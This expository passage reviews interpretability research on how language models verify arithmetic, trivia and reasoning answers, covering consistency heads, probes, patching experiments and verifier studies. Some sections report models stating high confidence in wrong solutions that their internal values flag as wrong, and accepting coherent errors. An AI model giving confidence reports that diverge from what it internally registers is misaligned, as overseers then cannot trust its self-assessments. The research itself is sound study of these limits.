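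## What happens inside a model when it checks arithmetic

Researchers can look inside a language model for the kind of failure that the Moses illusion reveals in people. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this for sums like the one about Jane's apples. They studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts): Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a version of it trained further on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini.

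Each prompt asked whether a solution contained mistakes, gave a short word problem with a worked solution, and ended with "The above reasoning is". The model's next word was its verdict, so it couldn't write out any reasoning first. The researchers wrote eight templates and filled in names, objects and numbers to make 6,000 pairs of prompts from each. The two prompts in a pair were the same except that one contained an error. All the sums added two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit result, and the wrong numbers were also between 10 and 19.

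In the main data set, each faulty solution had one wrong number, either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples") or in the conclusion. A model judged a pair of solutions correctly only if it rejected the faulty one and accepted the correct one.

### Finding the components behind a verdict

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each token, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier token and brings in more information from those with higher weights. The MLP then processes each token separately. All these components read from a running total called the residual stream and add their results to it, so the output of one component can affect any component in a later layer. Researchers call each such connection an edge. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 84,715 edges at each token position.

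Activation patching could test these edges one at a time, but it would take far too many runs. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge at once:

1. Run the model on the faulty solution and record the output of every component.
2. Run it on the correct solution and record the same outputs. Also record the verdict as a number P, the difference between the model's scores for "invalid" and "valid".
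3. Work backwards through the network to calculate how much P would change if each recorded value changed slightly. This is the gradient.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the two recorded outputs.

For a component with output z, the estimated effect is

(z in the faulty run − z in the correct run) × ∂P/∂z.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The estimate assumes that a large change in z has the same effect per unit as a tiny one, which is only roughly true in a neural network.

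The researchers ranked the edges by estimated effect and kept the top 100. They then added 20 at a time until the selected edges alone matched, to within 1%, the full model's difference in scores between faulty and correct solutions. The resulting set, called a circuit, contained between 100 and 900 edges depending on the model and template, less than 0.1% of the total.

The circuits for different templates shared many edges. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 edges shared by all eight templates were enough to detect a wrong conclusion. The circuit for detecting a wrong sum had 245 edges, including 49 of those 53. The model therefore seems to detect both errors in much the same way. We would expect this if it compares the two written numbers, since either error makes them differ. But redoing the addition would also expose both errors, so the circuits alone don't show which method the model uses.

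### Consistency heads

Most of the important edges were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. There the researchers found attention heads whose weights depended on whether the digits in the sum matched those in the conclusion. One of these heads is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. When both numbers were 13, it linked the first digit of one to the first digit of the other, and did the same for the second digits. When one number was 13 and the other 16, it linked only the first digits. (Every number in the test began with 1, so the first digits always matched.)

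When the solution read "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples", this head behaved just as it did for a correct solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues found several such heads in every model and call them consistency heads. They also found heads that do the opposite, linking digits that differ.

A head can attend to a digit without affecting the verdict. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews work from 2019 onwards that led researchers to stop treating attention weights as evidence of what a model relies on. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore tested whether the models fail when the same wrong number appears in both places, as they should if the verdict depends mainly on consistency heads. The table shows the share of pairs that each model judged correctly.

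| Model | Only the sum is wrong | Only the conclusion is wrong | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

All four models complete these equations without error, so under Zhou's limit they would have no false acceptances if they recomputed. Their actual rates were far above zero. The mathematics model's rate can be estimated from the table. It correctly judged 99% of the pairs with a single error, so it must accept at least 99% of correct solutions. Its failures on the last test must therefore come almost entirely from faulty solutions, of which it must have failed to reject about 95% or more.

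Further training in mathematics made this model almost perfect at spotting mismatched numbers, but even worse than the original model at spotting a wrong sum that the conclusion repeats. If it had been tested only on mismatched numbers, it would have looked like an excellent verifier.

Results also varied widely between templates. Phi-3-Mini averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across the eight templates. It must therefore have failed on more than half of the pairs in at least one template, although the arithmetic was equally easy in all of them.

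To test whether consistency heads influence the verdict, the researchers gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B solutions with the same wrong number in both places. They replaced the attention weights of six consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 with weights from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the errors. The other models also improved, and in the mathematics model, replacing the weights of only two heads was enough. As a control, they repeated the experiment with randomly chosen heads.

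However, they also multiplied the copied weights by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention weights for a token normally add up to one, so the copied signal was about three times as strong as any the head produces by itself. The experiment shows that amplified consistency heads can change the verdict, but it doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength. The models' failure on repeated errors is better evidence that they rely on comparing the numbers, because it doesn't depend on any intervention.

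### Where the correct sum appears

The models can add 5 and 8, but the result doesn't affect their verdict. To find out where the correct sum appears, Bertolazzi and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained here to predict the sum from the numbers in one layer. A linear probe can only multiply these numbers by fixed weights and add them up, so if it succeeds, the layer must already contain the information in an accessible form. The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 4,000 examples with the same wrong number in both places and tested it on 800 others. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes could predict the correct sum only in the higher layers. Most edges in the circuit the researchers traced for completing "5 + 8 =" were also in higher layers.

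Suppose the model reads "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". As it processes the equation, its higher layers compute 13, because the model is always predicting what comes next. When it reaches the conclusion, attention heads in the middle layers attend to the sum. These heads can use only the output of the layers below them, which includes the written 16 but not the 13 computed in higher layers. The two written numbers match, and the model accepts the solution.

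This order doesn't rule out recomputation. A 28-layer model has a few layers left after the correct sum appears around layer 22, and those layers could in principle compare the sum with the written number. But by then, the comparison the models normally rely on has already happened.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by making the result available in an earlier layer. While Qwen-2.5-1.5B processes the first digit of the sum, the 1, it predicts the next digit, so its higher layers should contain a 3. The researchers added the residual stream at layer 22 for this token to the residual stream at layer 1 for the next token, the written 6. All the layers above could then use both the expected digit and the written one.

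Accuracy on the repeated errors rose from 12% to about 93%. The model also had to accept the correct solution in each pair, so a greater willingness to reject solutions can't alone explain the gain. Accuracy stayed about the same when only the sum was wrong. The mathematics model and Phi-3-Mini also improved a great deal. Llama-3.2-3B, in which the researchers moved information from layer 16 to layer 2, improved less.

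### How strong is the layer explanation?

Other studies also find that sums appear in the later layers. For *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of the numbers being added, with 88% to 100% accuracy. The probes could reliably read the first digit of the correct sum only in the later layers. Accuracy there passed 90%, even though the model got half of the sums wrong. The researchers concluded from this delay that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves, because probes that could add should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available. The researchers think the later layers more likely contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probes refine.

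*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the sum of two digits appears abruptly at around layer 24, together with information about the carry. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reviews evidence that the neurons most important for arithmetic are mainly in the middle and later layers. Each neuron responds to particular patterns in the numbers, and the answer comes from combining many of these rules of thumb. So even when a model recomputes a sum, it may be combining partial clues rather than adding column by column as people do on paper.

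However, probes can mislead in both directions, including by missing information that is present. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made copies of word problems that differed in only one digit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt identified this digit barely better than chance. A probe that compared the copies identified it 88% of the time on average, so the information was present. A probe's failure to find the correct sum in the lower layers is therefore weak evidence that the sum is missing there. This problem is smaller when prompts differ only in their numbers, because ordinary probes then identify the digits almost perfectly. Bertolazzi and colleagues' prompts are closer to that case, since they use only eight templates.

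A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city. A probe at the end of the question could identify the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing everything the model had stored at that position with values from another question did not change the model's answer.

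In another experiment, Shalev Merin gave a model two-step sums to answer immediately, in which the second step needs the result of the first. Shalev Merin then took the five token positions between the first equation and the answer, and replaced the model's internal values there, at every layer, with values from another problem. If the model had been carrying the first result forward through these positions, its answer should have changed accordingly, but this happened in at most 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the values at one of the original numbers changed the answer as predicted in 88% to 90%. The model seems to have returned to the original numbers, even though it needed the intermediate result. This fits Bertolazzi and colleagues' finding that a sum a model can work out at an equation doesn't affect what the model does later in the text.

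The effect of moving late information into early layers also has more than one possible explanation. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tried a similar method, called back-patching, on questions that require two facts in a row. It concluded that the first fact sometimes arrives too late for the model to look up the second, and that moving it to an earlier layer gives the model more time. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that the added information may instead strengthen a weak memory of the right answer. The same may be true of the sums, because the intervention gives the model a strong hint of the correct digit. An improvement therefore shows that the model can use the digit once it has it, but doesn't prove that the delay was the only obstacle.

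Comparing the models also gives mixed evidence. If the delay is the problem, models in which the correct sum appears earlier should detect more of the repeated errors. Phi-3-Mini had the clearest signs of the correct sum in its middle layers and was the best at detecting these errors. But the mathematics model also had some information about the sum in its middle layers, and it was the worst at detecting them. An early result may help, but the model must also have learned to use it.

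It is therefore well established that, when the written numbers agree, these four models accept wrong sums they could have corrected. The order of the layers is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Checking an attempt against a target

Bertolazzi and colleagues' models judged solutions supplied by others. Another 2025 experiment studied a model that checks its own attempts at CountDown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the game with the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of thought. In every attempt, the trained model wrote out the calculation, then added either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. Because the verdict came at a predictable place, the researchers could examine what happened just before it.

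They first trained a probe to distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones, then looked for neurons whose effect on the residual stream resembled the direction the probe found. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, to the stream, making some words more likely and others less likely. Some of the vectors they found made words such as "success" more likely, and others did the same for words such as "incorrect" or "failed". The researchers later found similar vectors in a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

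The activity of these neurons reflects the model's verdict but doesn't explain how the model reaches it. To find out, the researchers looked for attention heads that attend to the target number as the model completes an attempt. They found 33, about 6% of all the heads in the model, and called them previous-token heads. When they switched off these heads in 300 games that the model had solved correctly, it almost always failed to recognise its solution and kept trying new combinations. Switching off just three heads in layer 17 had the same effect and reduced the activity of the "success" neurons to around zero or below.

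Switching off the "success" neurons directly was less effective, but the intervention worked better when the "failed" neurons were switched off too. In this type of network, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative output. An inactive "failed" neuron therefore adds a little of the opposite of "failed", which helps the model conclude that the attempt works. Switching the neuron off removes that contribution.

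Other ways of selecting heads produced different sets of 8 to 17 that could also disable verification, so the three heads are not the whole mechanism. In Qwen2.5-3B before its training on the game, switching off all the previous-token heads still had a strong effect, but the three heads mattered less. The training had apparently strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The 14-billion-parameter model was harder to disrupt. The researchers had to switch off hundreds of its 1,920 heads, and even then it usually called a correct solution wrong and then corrected itself ("Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works").

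### Is comparing with the target a sound check?

In both experiments, heads in the middle layers compare numbers in the text. But the comparison is much more useful in CountDown, because the target comes from the question and an error in the model's arithmetic can't change it. In the apples problem, both numbers come from the solution being checked, and the conclusion can repeat the mistake in the sum.

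The CountDown check is still only as reliable as the written arithmetic. In one published example, the model was asked to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38, and it wrote "87 - 38 - 3 = 116 - 3 = 113 (not 46)". 87 − 38 is actually 49, so the expression equals 46. The model was right that 113 is not 46, but it rejected a correct solution because it had miscalculated. A certificate check would have to evaluate the expression reliably before comparing the result with the target.

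The opposite error, accepting a wrong solution, should be much rarer in CountDown. Suppose a model miscalculates 10% of its attempts and its wrong results are spread evenly over 100 numbers. It will reject about 10% of the correct expressions it writes but accept only about 0.1% of the wrong ones, because a miscalculation has to land on the target by chance. With the sums about apples, by contrast, a conclusion that copies the wrong result passes the comparison every time. The false acceptance rate in CountDown would be higher if the model's mistakes tended towards the target, for example because it had already predicted that the attempt would work.

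The comparison can also fail. When the researchers added the direction they had found for correct attempts to the model's internal values, the model correctly wrote that 87 − 38 + 3 was 52 but added "Yes, we got it!", although the target in the prompt was still 46. Its verdict no longer depended on whether the result matched the target. The researchers published only a few examples of this and didn't measure how often it happens.

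The researchers limit their conclusions to checks the model can make against something in its context. Many tasks have no stated target, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

### What is known about larger models

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only small models and sums of single digits, and edge attribution patching may miss components that matter. They say it is still unknown whether their findings extend to larger models with better arithmetic.

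Several studies from 2026 examined the internals of larger models, but they address related questions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a related form of patching on models that rate text. It found that these models use a shared set of components across answer formats, and separate components to turn the judgement into a score or a label. In one example, where Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences, the shared components included some in early layers that encode the text and some in late layers that evaluate it. Changing the output of one head in layer 45 raised the rating from 3 to 4. So evaluation doesn't always finish in the middle layers, although rating similarity requires no calculation whose result could arrive too late for the evaluation to use.

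*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined why much deeper models make sign errors in mathematics. No single attention head accounted for the wrong sign. The strongest head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the MLPs, and switching it off didn't correct any answers. Switching off every attention head in layer 77 of a Qwen model didn't correct any of 191 errors either. The study examined how models make errors, not how they detect them, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't expect to find a handful of heads that control verification in a large model.

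Probes have also found signs of errors in models with up to 72 billion parameters, again mostly in the higher layers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's internal values whether its reasoning had led to a wrong answer.

None of these studies repeated the test with the same wrong number in both places. A deeper model might compute an easy sum many layers before its output and learn to use the result to judge the claim. But harder calculations may need those remaining layers, so a large model could check single-digit sums by recomputing them and still judge longer ones by whether the numbers agree.

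## A separate internal signal that an answer is wrong

The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied accepted wrong sums when their consistency heads found the same number in two places. Such heads have nothing to compare in the answer to a trivia question. A model that has just named the wrong river gave that river the highest probability, so if it checked its answer using only the same probabilities, it would rarely reject it. Yet models do reject some of their own wrong answers, even when limited to a one-word reply. Researchers at Google DeepMind have traced these rejections to information that a model stores just after the answer and that differs from the probabilities that produced the answer.

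### First-order and second-order confidence

People also notice many of their mistakes without feedback (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012, *Metacognition in human decision-making*). *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several models of how they do it. Suppose someone has to say whether a blurry pattern is moving left or right.

In a first-order model, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it. When a person chooses between "left" and "right", stronger evidence for "right" makes them more confident in choosing it. If the evidence had favoured "left", they would have chosen "left", so their confidence in their choice never falls below 50%. They can be unsure of the choice, but they can't conclude that it was wrong.

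In a second-order model, confidence draws on another sample of evidence, which is correlated with the one behind the choice but not identical to it. Someone might choose "right" on weak evidence and realise the mistake because the other sample clearly favours "left". How many errors people catch depends on how noisy this other sample is and how closely it follows the first. If the two always agree, the person can't detect any errors.

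Fleming and Daw also describe a post-decisional model, which can detect errors too. In this model, new evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the earlier evidence.

For a language model, the obvious first-order signal is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's verdicts on its own answers depend on anything else. A model that sometimes rejects its own answers could be using token probabilities alone. A trivia question has many possible answers, so even the most probable one may have a probability of only 20%, and the model could reject it for that reason. The researchers therefore had to test whether token probabilities explain which answers the model rejects.

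### Asking a model to verify its own answers

Gemma 3 27B first wrote a short answer to each of 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer and had to reply "Y" or "N" to say whether the answer was correct. It then answered the question again.

Gemma's first answer was right 75.5% of the time. Gemma accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the answers it accepted were therefore right, about six percentage points more than if it had accepted everything.

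The researchers measured sensitivity with d-prime (d′), a statistic from signal detection analysis:

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. A verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0, however often it accepts answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, which accepted 95.0% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones. The z values are 1.64 and 0.01, so d′ is 1.63, compared with 1.67 for Gemma. Gemma was about as good as Qwen at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and accepted more of the wrong ones mainly because it was more inclined to accept any answer.

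In a further experiment, Gemma judged wrong answers, or foils, that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. Hard foils were plausible answers of the right kind, easy foils were on topic but clearly wrong, and unrelated foils came from a different subject. The table compares these foils with Gemma's own wrong answers to the same questions. Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout.

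| Wrong answers | False acceptance rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Hard foils | 31% | 2.57 |
| Easy foils | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated foils | 2% | 5.08 |

We would expect this from a verifier that judges by plausibility. A verifier that recalled the right answer and required a match would reject all three kinds of foil equally often on questions it could answer. The gap between 59% and 31% doesn't show that Gemma favours its own answers, because its own wrong answers (the first row) come only from questions it got wrong, while the foils cover all the questions, most of which it could answer.

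### What predicts the verdict

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Kumaran and colleagues compared the wrong answers Gemma accepted with the wrong answers it rejected. They measured the difference with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A value of 0.5 means the score separates the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

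Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.481, no better than chance. The confidence Gemma stated before it was asked to verify the answer had an AUROC of 0.737. Adding token probabilities to stated confidence did not improve the predictions.

Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of how strongly a model favours an answer, because they also depend on wording. If a model divides its probability among "JFK", "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy", each version gets a lower probability than the answer as a whole. This could explain part of the difference between 0.481 and 0.737.

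Stated confidence was also no better than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.76). So the verdicts seem to rest on a signal separate from the token probabilities, though that signal can still be wrong.

### A judgement stored after the answer

The verification prompt has a line break between the answer and the request to verify it, so what the model computes at the line break can't depend on that request.

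Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma's internal values at this token. Among wrong answers, a probe at layer 30 of 62 predicted Gemma's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. The verdict was therefore largely determined before Gemma received the question. The probe's scores tracked the verdict more closely than the truth, with a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's yes or no but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

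An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models use what they store at the line break. The researchers copied Gemma's internal values at that position from a question on which it was confident to one on which it was not. Gemma then stated higher confidence in the second answer, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying in the opposite direction lowered its confidence. Copying between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the line break must carry information about confidence and not only about the content of the answer.

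The researchers also blocked the flow of information between tokens. When they blocked information from the question and answer from reaching the last token of the prompt, where the model states its confidence, its ratings changed no more than in a control test. When they blocked information from the line break, about 21% of the ratings changed. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored judgement instead of evaluating the answer again when asked. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal values at the line break explained 38%.

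The later paper tested whether the same token supports error detection. Replacing the answer in Gemma's input with an average of many answers reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original values at the line break in layer 30 then raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring them at the next token had no effect, although probes could read the verdict there too.

But removing the information at the line break alone did no harm. The last token of the answer carries much of the same information, and disruption in the middle layers made Gemma noticeably worse only when the researchers disrupted both tokens. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the answer token disrupted and 0.31 with both disrupted. The line break is therefore one of at least two places that can support the verdict. The restored values could also have helped by giving later layers the answer itself, and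 the researchers ran the exchange between different questions only for stated confidence.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

When the models answered the questions again, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% and Qwen's from 58.5% to 63.2%. Gemma always chose the most probable next token, so these gains can't come from random sampling.

The gains are modest because Gemma missed most of its errors and usually replaced the ones it caught with another wrong answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, and in both groups about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.524). The probe at the line break did slightly better (0.614).

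With foils, by contrast, between 83% and 89% of Gemma's changes led to the right answer. Gemma could usually answer those questions correctly already. Its own errors are concentrated on questions where it lacks the relevant fact, and detecting an error doesn't supply that fact.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar limit in mathematics. They asked two Qwen models to retry only the problems the models had got wrong, which amounts to perfect error detection. Accuracy rose by just one percentage point, and it fell by three points when the models retried every problem.

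### Recognition or recall?

Kumaran and colleagues compare the signal to recognition. A model has to recall a fact to answer a question, but it can judge a finished answer by looking back at both the question and the answer and assessing how well they fit. People can likewise fail to remember a name and still know that a suggested one is wrong. Zbrodoff and Logan give much the same account of how people verify sums.

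If this is right, the signal is a compatibility check that improves on comparing digits by using what the model has learned about the world. Among wrong answers, the probe's scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with token probabilities, so the signal isn't simply a measure of how likely the model was to produce the answer. It also doesn't look like a fresh derivation, because Gemma often rejected an answer without being able to produce the right one, and foils that fitted the question better passed more often.

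However, the model might also recall a rival answer at the line break and compare the two. Even a wrong rival could lead the model to reject its first answer. The probes predict verdicts and later success, but they don't show whether the model represents another answer.

Recognition should work best for facts that appeared in training, and Gemma's results on another task fit this. The task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair of sentences is new, so the model can't recognise the answer as a familiar fact. Its verdicts on its own answers varied much only in the "neutral" cases, where it accepted 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, a d′ of only 0.53. It was also more confident in the wrong answers it accepted than in the right ones.

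Kumaran and colleagues call their findings evidence of a second-order system. The findings count against a pure first-order account, but Fleming and Daw's post-decisional model can also explain error detection, and a language model does process its answer further after writing it. Unlike the other two, the second-order model predicts that making a choice gives people information about their own evidence. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Their confidence predicted their accuracy better when they gave it after the decision than before. The experiments on Gemma mainly test the first-order account and don't include such a comparison.

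### Noticing a fault without reporting it

A model may also contain signs of an error that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* (2026) examined this with base models, most of which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers chose 51 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, that Qwen2.5-1.5B had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. They registered in advance what would count as evidence that the model could still tell good solutions from bad ones, and the model met none of these criteria.

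They then ran a different test on models with up to 72 billion parameters, introducing errors into a solution's reasoning and measuring whether the final answer became less probable. Its probability hardly fell, and they concluded that no model of this kind could tell the altered reasoning from the original. But *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, another account of the same work, explains that a reviewer noticed the altered solutions still displayed the original final answer. A model could predict the answer by copying it, so the test couldn't detect whether the errors had any effect.

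The researchers designed four new tests and ran them on eleven model configurations. One test measured how improbable each token of a solution was to the model, and the altered tokens stood out as improbable on every problem. They call this perception and contrast it with verbalisation, the ability to give a correct yes or no verdict. All the Qwen models and all the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could do both to some degree, but the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 gave almost the same verdicts on correct and faulty solutions.

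After five minutes of training on 1,000 examples of yes and no verdicts, the difference between the Llama model's verdicts on correct and faulty solutions rose from zero to 2.67 on the study's scale. The model must already have had information about whether a solution was correct, because so little training could hardly have taught it to check competition mathematics.

"Perception" may be too strong a word. An altered number can be improbable because it contradicts a number a few lines earlier, and a model can detect that contradiction without following the argument. The test shows that models respond to faults in the reasoning, but a compatibility check would produce the same response. The original test still counts as a failure, so the results give no reason to expect a model to train itself on problems it can't solve.

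Models that reason in writing can also state high confidence in a wrong solution when their internal values indicate that it is wrong. Yuan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in their solutions from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. A probe on the internal values of Qwen2.5-3B distinguished correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the stated ratings.

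Larger models do act on some such signal. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* describes a game in which models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Most models tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. But the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly was at most 0.32, and some of that may come from visible clues such as question length.

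### Probing answers in the middle of reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" and starts again. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the model's internal values show which of these intermediate answers are correct. The researchers split long chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and trained a small probe on the last layer at the end of each part.

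The probes generally had AUROCs above 0.7 on mathematics problems, and over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. They were also well calibrated, meaning that when a probe gave answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them were. The signal was weaker in a model not trained in long reasoning, and it also depended on the subject. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on similar problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

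Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop that model as soon as the probe rated an answer likely enough to be correct. The model wrote 24% less text, and its accuracy barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently. But the probe had the advantage of training on thousands of answers labelled as right or wrong, and the model had no such labels when it decided whether to continue.

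### Does the probe detect errors or difficulty?

A probe can perform well without detecting any errors, because hard problems produce more wrong answers. If it detects only how hard a problem is, it will still usually give wrong answers a lower score. This could also explain part of the saving that Zhang and colleagues found, since a probe that detects easy problems could be used to stop early on them.

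Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how large this effect can be. In 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution. It scored 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 when separating right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Bulut notes that signals at intermediate answers, which Zhang and colleagues studied, may hold up better.

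Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem. In three of four models, the probe gave wrong attempts clearly higher error scores than right ones. In the fourth, a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal. But the probe was poor at choosing between attempts. When it was used to pick one of twelve solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, 62% of the picks were right, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. Much of its AUROC of 0.95 must therefore come from differences between problems.

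The signal in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain this way. They sampled 20 responses to each question to estimate how well Gemma knew the answer. After they accounted for this estimate, the probe at the line break still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer. They also used foils to vary the answer to the same question, and Gemma's verdicts varied with the answer.

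Other researchers have tried to remove such shortcuts from the data. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built pairs of programs that differ only in the fault that makes one incorrect. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balanced the training answers so that a probe couldn't rely on their length or phrasing, and found a signal that carried over to other data sets. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, across questions, internal values early in the reasoning add little to what difficulty already predicts about whether an answer is right, but they can still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

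## What models do when they can reason before the verdict

Gemma had to verify its answers by replying with a single letter. A verifier that writes out its reasoning first can solve the problem again, and its text gives some evidence of whether it does. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues examined this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both a generator and a verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics (2,347 problems), one in college-level knowledge (1,196) and three in reasoning in ordinary language (901).

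Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The share of right attempts is the model's solve accuracy on that problem, and the average across models measures how easy the problem is. For each generator and problem, the researchers chose eight attempts, four right and four wrong where possible, for the verifiers to judge. They prompted the verifier to identify any mistakes, explain its thinking and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The prompt didn't include the right answer or an instruction to solve the problem.

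### Signs of recomputation

Verifiers recognise correct answers more easily on easy problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate. On hard problems their own answer is often wrong, so they reject correct candidates. The verifiers' success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The candidate answer of 1/3 was correct, but GPT-4o rejected it after calculating 1/5.

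To measure how common this is, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level. They had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check whether GPT-4o's reasoning about each answer included its own solution, and whether that solution contained mistakes. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer.

This is evidence that GPT-4o sometimes recomputes, but it doesn't show how often. The figure comes from one verifier and covers only the cases where it rejected a correct answer. GPT-4.1-mini was also told to count partial and implicit solutions, so it may have included cases where GPT-4o misjudged one step and never derived an answer.

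The length of GPT-4o's replies suggests that it often verifies a solution without solving the whole problem again. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, it wrote 482 tokens on average to solve a problem but only 193 to verify a solution by Qwen3-4B. A verifier can write less by reusing steps from the candidate solution, but then it also repeats any errors in those steps.

### Errors that hold together

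In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. The choice of problems doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once and took one wrong answer per problem from each generator.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how coherent the wrong answers are. In their example, the task is to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Of the 36 combinations, 25 consist of two odd primes and one consists of two 2s, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then contradicted itself and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution.

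GPT-4o claimed that both numbers must be odd, overlooking the case in which both choose 2. The rest of its solution followed from this mistake and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the claim in its explanation. It had the knowledge to reject the answer, just as people who accept that Moses took animals on the Ark know that it was Noah.

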